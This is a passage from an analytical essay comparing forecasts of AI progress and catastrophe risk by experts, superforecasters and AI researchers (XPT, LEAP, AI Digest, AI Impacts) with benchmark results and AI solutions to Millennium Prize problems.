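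McCluskey guessed that about half of his team's disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century. *The Extinction Tournament* makes a similar guess. It supposes that superforecasters gave AGI by 2100 about an 80% chance, and superintelligence about a 50% chance if AGI arrived, or 40% overall. Someone who was certain of superintelligence but otherwise agreed with the superforecasters would have a risk estimate two and a half times as high as theirs, and the experts' estimate was still more than twice that.

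### How the AI forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first batch of questions, which included four tests of AI ability (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*). The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Test | What an AI system has to do | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
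| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about passages several thousand words long, written so that skimming is not enough | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reach gold-medal standard, by 2025, in a contest of six hard problems that require written proofs | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI did better than either group expected on all four. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the four results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so the experts underestimated progress by less.

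The four tests favour the experts' view of AI progress, but their combined weight as evidence is probably much closer to that of a single test than to that of four independent ones. On each test, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the tests are unrelated. The same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four, so a person who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong on every test.

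The organisers had earlier reported little or no difference between the groups on three questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores in 2030. Both findings can be right, because people whose central forecasts are close may still give very different probabilities to an extreme result. Suppose one person expects a score of 65 and another expects 60, and both describe their uncertainty with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The first gives a 6.7% chance to a score of 80 or more, about three times the second's 2.3%.

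Spending on AI also exceeded the forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. By mid-2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, a leak had put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million. Karger expected both medians to be too low, and the superforecasters' to miss by more.

### Why the groups tied over all the questions

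The institute counts 172 questions in the XPT, probably because it treats each date as a separate question. By mid-2025, 38 of them had known outcomes. On those 38, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

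The experts' advantage on AI largely disappears in an average over 38 questions. If the four AI results are treated as yes-or-no questions, someone who gave the experts' probabilities would have an average Brier score of 0.58 on them, and someone who gave the superforecasters' would have 0.82, a large gap. If the two tied on the other 34 questions, the gap over all 38 would be only 0.025.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but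 less accurate about climate. This makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special insight. They may have shared a common tendency among experts to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI then did progress quickly. However, the comparison is weak evidence because it includes only nine climate experts.

The typical member of each group did no better than two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave some weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but not that it beat the trend method.

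The Forecasting Research Institute says these methods did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and many others concerned quantities that change slowly. If a method gives an event no chance and it doesn't occur, the method gets a perfect Brier score of 0. A person who gave it 5% scores 0.0025, slightly worse, even if 5% was the right answer given what anyone knew. The person scores better than the method only if the event happens, and over three years few such events do. The tie with simple methods therefore mainly shows that three fairly ordinary years are a weak test of judgement about extraordinary events, not that judgement is useless. The same weakness limits any comparison between superforecasters and experts.

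### Accuracy and worry

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each kind of long-term risk, including risk from AI, were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

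However, the accuracy measure covers all 38 questions, including those on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Someone could predict AI progress accurately and still get an average score because of errors on other topics, such as hydrogen. The institute's summary gives no separate correlation for the AI questions, but it would probably differ. Experts gave the AI results higher probabilities than superforecasters did and were also more worried about AI, so in a sample that mixed the two groups, accuracy about AI should correlate with higher risk estimates.

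Since nearly everyone underestimated AI on these tests, the most accurate people would mostly be those who had expected the fastest progress. A correlation between accuracy and worry would therefore mainly show that people who expect fast progress give higher risk estimates, which is one of the three things that should be true if speed explains the gap. It would not show that they were right about the danger. Karger's comparison of the most and least worried participants also suggests that the link between expected speed and risk estimates was weak. He noticed that, even among experts, those who expected the most spending on AI training did not differ much in their risk estimates from those who expected the least.

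A short test could also hide a real link. Suppose the true correlation between skill at forecasting AI and worry about AI is 0.3, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in people's scores on a few questions. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone quite often produces correlations nearly that large, and among 30 AI experts it can easily produce larger ones. A result near zero is therefore better evidence against a strong relationship between accuracy and worry than against a moderate one.

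Another test of the link is whether surprising progress makes people more worried. ChatGPT appeared a month after the tournament ended, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters that May, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly did not want to change their estimates. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. Users may have revised their estimates because AI had arrived faster than they expected, but anyone can join the site, so part of the rise may have come from new, more worried users.

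### Explanations for the gap

The experts may have been worried about AI before they became experts. People who find the arguments for AI catastrophe convincing are probably more likely to take a job studying it than people who find them weak, so a survey of specialists would find a lot of worry even if studying the subject changed nobody's mind. The XPT sample fits this explanation. In addition to the experts' ties to effective altruism, 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

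Selection may also have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and did not expect to enjoy it, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Self-selection into the field does not show which side is mistaken, because people would also be drawn to it if the arguments for concern were good.

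The experts in the XPT do not seem to have been pessimistic about every risk. They put the risk of extinction by 2100 from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 0.004%, nearly the same as the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction through nuclear war, the nuclear experts gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. This sevenfold gap is almost as large as the eightfold gap for AI, although the speed of AI progress should matter little to nuclear risk. Whatever made the groups disagree about nuclear war may also have made them disagree about AI. One possible cause is self-selection, since people who fear nuclear war are presumably more likely to become nuclear experts. The comparison is suggestive at most because it depends on about a dozen nuclear experts.

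It also fits the idea that superforecasters rely on how often things have happened before. Astral Codex Ten points out that the groups gave similar answers where there was a clear record, such as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They diverged on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, for which there is little or no record. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw the latest AI progress as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and remembered that the internet had raised growth less than its enthusiasts predicted.

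The success of the simple methods shows that past frequencies are a good starting point, but they can't determine the size of an unprecedented risk because the answer depends on which past record one chooses. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it will happen in the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Based on 200 years of industrial technology without a catastrophe, the chance of a first one in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 would be 28%. Based on 300,000 years of human existence without one, it would be 0.03%. Both groups' medians for AI lie between these figures. Choosing a record requires an argument about what AI resembles, and the two sides already disagreed about that.

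People also find it hard to put small probabilities into numbers. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. These people seem to have meant "very unlikely" and used whatever figure was available to express it.

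Examples can make people more accurate too. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting, she first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. That question has a known answer, but nobody can check whether one in 30 million is a better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI than 2%.

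The organisers have not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, who should be less easily swayed. The two groups agreed on the risk of natural extinction, which suggests that they could handle very small probabilities when they had data. Difficulty with such probabilities might explain some of the 200-fold gap between their estimates of extinction by 2030. It seems a poor explanation for the gap between 12% and 2% on catastrophe by 2100, since forecasters often use probabilities of that size.

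Karger and his colleagues prefer a psychological explanation. They argue that people who will never face embarrassing feedback look for evidence that confirms what they already think. This would explain why the strongly worried participants were extreme only about the distant future, and why neither side changed its mind. Karger and his colleagues add that the worried participants overestimated how worried other people were. But a well-reasoned belief that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s would also produce moderate forecasts for 2024 and extreme forecasts for 2100, so this pattern does not show that the worried participants were reasoning badly.

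The next questions resolve in 2030 and cover more of what the groups disagreed about. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

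## Benchmark forecasts made since 2024, compared with results

The XPT's participants underestimated AI progress, but they made their forecasts just before ChatGPT appeared, so they had little recent progress to extrapolate from. People forecasting since the end of 2024 have had much more, and many of their questions already have answers. Comparing their forecasts with those answers shows whether forecasters have become better at predicting AI progress, and whether experts and superforecasters still disagree about it.

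### A one-year survey of mostly worried forecasters

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so the typical respondent was far more worried than the typical XPT superforecaster.

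The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time the survey opened, so some benchmarks have two starting scores.

| Benchmark | What an AI system has to do | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve open-ended machine-learning problems (a score of 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
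| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Exploit weaknesses in software, in tasks from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

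The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median was 7 points too high for SWE-Bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but later raised the result to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low.

The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the result partly by luck. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled out. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend and considered only how difficult the tasks sounded. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores in case these drew attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

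Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the intended 80%. Respondents did worse at forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges contained it. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that someone who started from the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion.

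Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for people who expected such machines later; individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 39% of the time. Epoch AI reports no similar comparison between people with different views on risk, and such a comparison would be limited because the sample probably contained few people as unworried as the XPT's superforecasters.

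A forecaster's accuracy over one year may be weak evidence about their longer timelines, because two people can forecast the same FrontierMath score and still place AGI 20 years apart. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to doing real work.

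### LEAP's experts and superforecasters

LEAP's forecasters are a more conventional group than the AI Digest's readers, and most of them expected less progress. The table shows their median forecasts on three measures that already have results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
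| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

The 94% score on FrontierMath comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a scorecard by a writer on AI who is also a LEAP panellist. AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

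LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level that the median expert had expected five years later. The score is imprecise because, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. Its underlying success rate could plausibly lie between about 15% and 58%. The experts' forecast of 14% was still too low, because the question counts the best score and 14% amounts to about two problems. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, probably on a different set of problems, since the benchmark's maintainers change them regularly.

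LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert and superforecaster expected by the end of December happened in under three weeks. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on course for his forecast of six hours by the end of the year.

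The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so it would need fewer than one and a half doublings to reach eight. Even at seven months per doubling, it would get there in early 2027. METR might not be able to confirm this, because a system with an eight-hour horizon at 80% success would have a much longer one at 50%, perhaps above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

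Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on that question, the reverse of the XPT pattern. Across LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. Todd judges that superforecasters and the public made the largest underestimates of the past 18 months and that experts did somewhat better. By the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters gave almost identical forecasts of the time horizon at the end of the year, and the six-minute difference between them is too small to explain much disagreement about catastrophe.

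### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes in 2000. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 20.5% for superforecasters for the same year.

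AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The problem asks whether smooth motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that smooth motion can break down. The company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set the system to work on all six open problems a week earlier. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once, for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

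Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's software. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the system on their drafts and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that its staff and agents didn't see the pair's work before it became public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects how much of the proof to credit to AI working alone, though LEAP's question required only substantial assistance from AI.

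On 20 November, Alpöge, of Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. Claude's part was probably large enough to satisfy LEAP's rules. Alpöge said that he had pointed the way and Claude had proposed the key chain of steps, according to Huxiu's Chinese news report *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证*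 (2026).

Even so, LEAP may score the forecasts for 2027 as if AI had failed, because its question requires the Clay institute to report that someone has found a solution. The two-year wait in the prize rules makes this unlikely before late 2028, although the institute could in principle comment sooner. A 10% forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. A forecaster who thought AI incapable of the mathematics could therefore score very well because of the prize rules. The 2030 question allows more time, but the institute took over seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

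Many forecasters had these rules in mind, which partly justifies their low figures but doesn't explain all of the error. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. A two-year wait would have made that almost impossible, so they were presumably forecasting only whether AI would solve the mathematics. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He calls that forecast "woefully off" and blames his view of AI rather than the rules. On Metaculus (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 under stricter terms that required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

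### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people expected more progress than occurred. The best-documented case is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. On the revised estimate, progress in 2025 was about 75% as fast as in the scenario. Todd, citing a later update from the group, puts the overall pace at 70–90%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months.

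The scenario described the group's most likely course of events, not its median forecast. The two differ when delays can be much longer than accelerations. Someone might think an event is most likely to happen in 2027 and still give it less than an even chance of happening by then. Events should therefore usually happen later than such a scenario describes. But this scenario was too slow in one respect, since it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

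Heads of AI companies have also tended to predict results too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, and that the result would come in "the next year or year and a half". OpenAI produced a solution 20 months later. By contrast, the president of the Clay institute said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored him or dismissed such statements as corporate publicity. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave 40% for 2030, told the Forecasting Research Institute that Hassabis's remark influenced him more than anything else.

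One good prediction doesn't show that company leaders are reliable in general. They seldom attach probabilities to their predictions, which makes them hard to score, and people may remember the ones that came true. The leaders also have money at stake. Their most important forecasts, which Murphy and colleagues summarise as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, have mostly not reached their target dates.

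Forecasters outside the companies also overestimated some outcomes. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up their results had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

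### Why most forecasts were too low

#### Expecting the older trend to return

AI progress sped up in 2024, and a year later it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. This was a sensible hedge, but progress continued at the faster pace and then sped up again.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest similar caution, since the median forecaster expected AI to improve more slowly than it recently had. The median forecast was that the horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December 2026, doubling about every seven months. A year earlier, one LEAP panellist had written that METR's results implied growth of four to ten times a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. At those rates, the horizon would have reached between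 4 and 7.5 hours by the end of 2026.

#### Reading S-shaped curves as straight lines

Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. Converting the scores to log-odds straightens the curve. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the share of problems a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. If a system's ability grows steadily, it tends to gain about the same amount in log-odds each year, even though its gains in percentage points vary a great deal.

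For example, the best FrontierMath score was 2% before o3, which is odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or log-odds of −3.9. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, or log-odds of −0.4, a gain of 3.5. The same gain in 2026 would bring the log-odds to 3.1 and the score to 96% by the end of the year. Adding another 38.7 percentage points instead would give a forecast of 79%. The actual score was 94% by September.

However, the calculation depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI measured o3 itself at 18.7%. If we use that as the score for the end of 2024, the log-odds method gives 67% for the end of 2026 and the straight line gives 63%. Both are far too low, and choosing the right curve would hardly have helped. From this starting point, the 94% reflects a real acceleration, so Todd's mistake about the trend probably explains more of the error than his mistake about curves.

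Assuming that progress follows an S-curve can also produce forecasts that are too high. Some of the AI Digest's respondents argued that SWE-Bench Verified scores were on the steep part of the curve and would soon approach 90%. Measured in log-odds, scores rose only about half as much as the median respondent expected. Epoch AI found no clear reason for the shortfall.

#### Doubting that benchmark skill carries over to new problems

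Many LEAP panellists knew that AI did well on mathematics tests but thought that research was a different kind of work. One wrote that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Another, a mathematician, thought that AI could apply known techniques but was incapable of deep creativity. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

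The argument was reasonable at the time, because benchmarks select problems that someone has already solved, and a system can sometimes guess the right answer without proving it. But in mathematics the gap was much smaller than expected. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted something similar in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

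Some panellists also doubted that anyone would try. One saw little economic incentive to build systems for problems so much harder than most useful work. But OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof and then said it would not claim the million-dollar prize. A company may value showing what its system can do far more than the prize money.

#### Forecasting methods that work elsewhere

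AI systems designed for forecasting have underestimated AI progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several now perform about as well as superforecasters on a general test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions settled so far favour short-term subjects with plenty of data. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI, whether people or machines use them. This suggests that part of the problem is the usual reliance on past rates and existing trends, rather than a dislike of hype, though AI systems learn from human writing and may have absorbed the same doubts.

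### What a missed benchmark implies about catastrophe

A forecaster who underestimated AI should now give faster progress a higher probability. How much this raises their risk estimate depends on their conditional risks, which benchmark scores don't measure. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters from the start, agree that the recent results were twice as likely under moderate progress by 2030, and three times as likely under rapid progress, as under slow progress. Each then multiplies their probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 1, 2 and 3, and rescales them to add up to 100%.

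| Invented person | Chance of rapid progress, before and after | Overall risk, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10%, 23% | 2%, 3.2% |
| Ben | 40%, 55% | 5%, 6.3% |
| Cleo | 10%, 23% | 5%, 8.1% |

Everyone becomes more worried. Ben's estimate, which was 2.5 times Ann's, is now less than twice hers because they disagreed only about speed and have seen the same evidence. Cleo's is still 2.5 times Ann's, and the gap between them has grown from 3 percentage points to almost 5. If experts and superforecasters mainly disagreed about speed, the surprises since 2024 should have brought their risk estimates closer together. If they mainly disagreed about how dangerous a given level of AI would be, the surprises could have raised both groups' estimates without narrowing the gap.

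The factors of two and three are invented, and a sceptic could defend smaller ones. AI is easier to train on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. LEAP's rapid scenario also requires AI to run companies and robots to work in unfamiliar homes. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. People who think catastrophe would require widespread use of AI therefore have less reason to raise their estimates.

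In a few of its questions, the AI Digest asked respondents whether, during 2025, OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' potential to cause several kinds of serious harm. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that rating also rose, from medium to high. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. The forecasters had therefore underestimated one of the dangers they worried about. But the ratings are OpenAI's own judgement of what its models could help someone do. The chance that anyone will use the models to kill a tenth of humanity also depends on safeguards, how hard it is to make and spread a weapon, and whether anyone tries.

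## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Asking the same people about both AI progress and risk is the simplest way to find out whether those who expect faster progress are also more worried. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the largest surveys that do this. Katja Grace, who leads them, has surveyed people who publish AI research four times since 2016. Specialists in AI safety, who answered a separate survey in 2026, expect AGI sooner than these researchers did and give much higher risk estimates, as the speed explanation predicts. But when the researchers' forecasts for AGI became much earlier in 2023, their median risk estimate did not change.

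### What AI Impacts asked

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the October 2023 survey round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All 2,778 respondents had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The researchers defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

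Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. For example, if three people are certain that the machines will arrive in 2035, 2045 and 2150 respectively, the averaged curve passes 50% in 2045, but the average of their dates is 2077.

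These researchers underestimated AI progress at least as badly as the forecasters in the XPT and LEAP did. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, within three years.

Grace and her colleagues asked about risk in several ways. In one version, which Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) reproduces, they asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. In another version, they asked for the probability that future advances in AI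 would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

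### Earlier dates, unchanged risk

The table compares the first three rounds, using the question with five outcomes.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of machines doing every task | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

Researchers' forecast date for powerful AI hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Their median risk estimate didn't change, and commenters on Manifold note that the mean fell from about 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. If researchers' worry depended heavily on how soon they expected powerful AI, their risk estimates should have clearly risen in 2023.

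The question assumes that the machines will exist and sets no end date, so a researcher who moved their date from 2060 to 2047 had no extra years of risk to count and no less doubt about whether the machines would arrive. Their answer should have risen only if they thought an early arrival was more dangerous in itself, for example because it leaves less time to prepare. The steady 5% suggests that most researchers gave this argument little weight. It is much weaker evidence about questions with a deadline, like those in the XPT, where an earlier arrival also leaves more years of risk before the deadline.

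Even if the question had set a deadline, the estimates might have changed too little to notice. If the danger were the same in every year after arrival, moving the arrival date from 2060 to 2047 would raise a 5% estimate for the next 100 years to about 6%. People asked for such estimates tend to answer 5% or 10%, so the median could easily have stayed at 5%.

Researchers may also have changed other beliefs. Two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity in 2023, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to discuss regulation. A researcher could have concluded that powerful AI was nearer and that people would now take more care with it. AI Impacts also drew a new sample for each round. It expanded the sample from two conferences to six venues in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

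It is also unclear how firmly the researchers believed their new date. The expected dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move than the main forecast, but the difference is still striking. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their judgement of what it would be able to do next.

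A trend in group averages can't show whether the researchers who give the earliest dates are also the most worried. Grace and colleagues report the answers on timing and risk separately and don't give the correlation between individuals' dates and their risk estimates, though their data should allow it. The question about high-level machine intelligence went to 1,714 people and the one about extinction to 1,321. If the questions were assigned independently, roughly 800 people answered both, which is enough for even a correlation of 0.07 to be statistically significant.

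### The 2024 round and a survey from November 2026

Grace ran the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates that expected dates moved earlier again, but not whether the median risk estimate again stayed at 5%.

Before the results came out, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a median above 5% at 69%. This is weak evidence, because the site uses play money and few people traded in this market. A higher median would fit the explanation that researchers became more worried because they expected faster progress, but it would not prove it, since they might have become more worried for other reasons in the same 14 months. Another median of 5% would be harder to reconcile with a strong link between expected dates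 and worry, because the dates would have moved earlier twice without changing the typical answer.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. AI Impacts' respondents were divided in 2023 over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so opinion in the field may have shifted. However, researchers' support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance may find that intolerable and support a halt, while someone who gives it 20% may oppose one because they expect rival countries to carry on. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether expecting fast progress makes people think catastrophe more likely.

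### Safety leaders in February 2026

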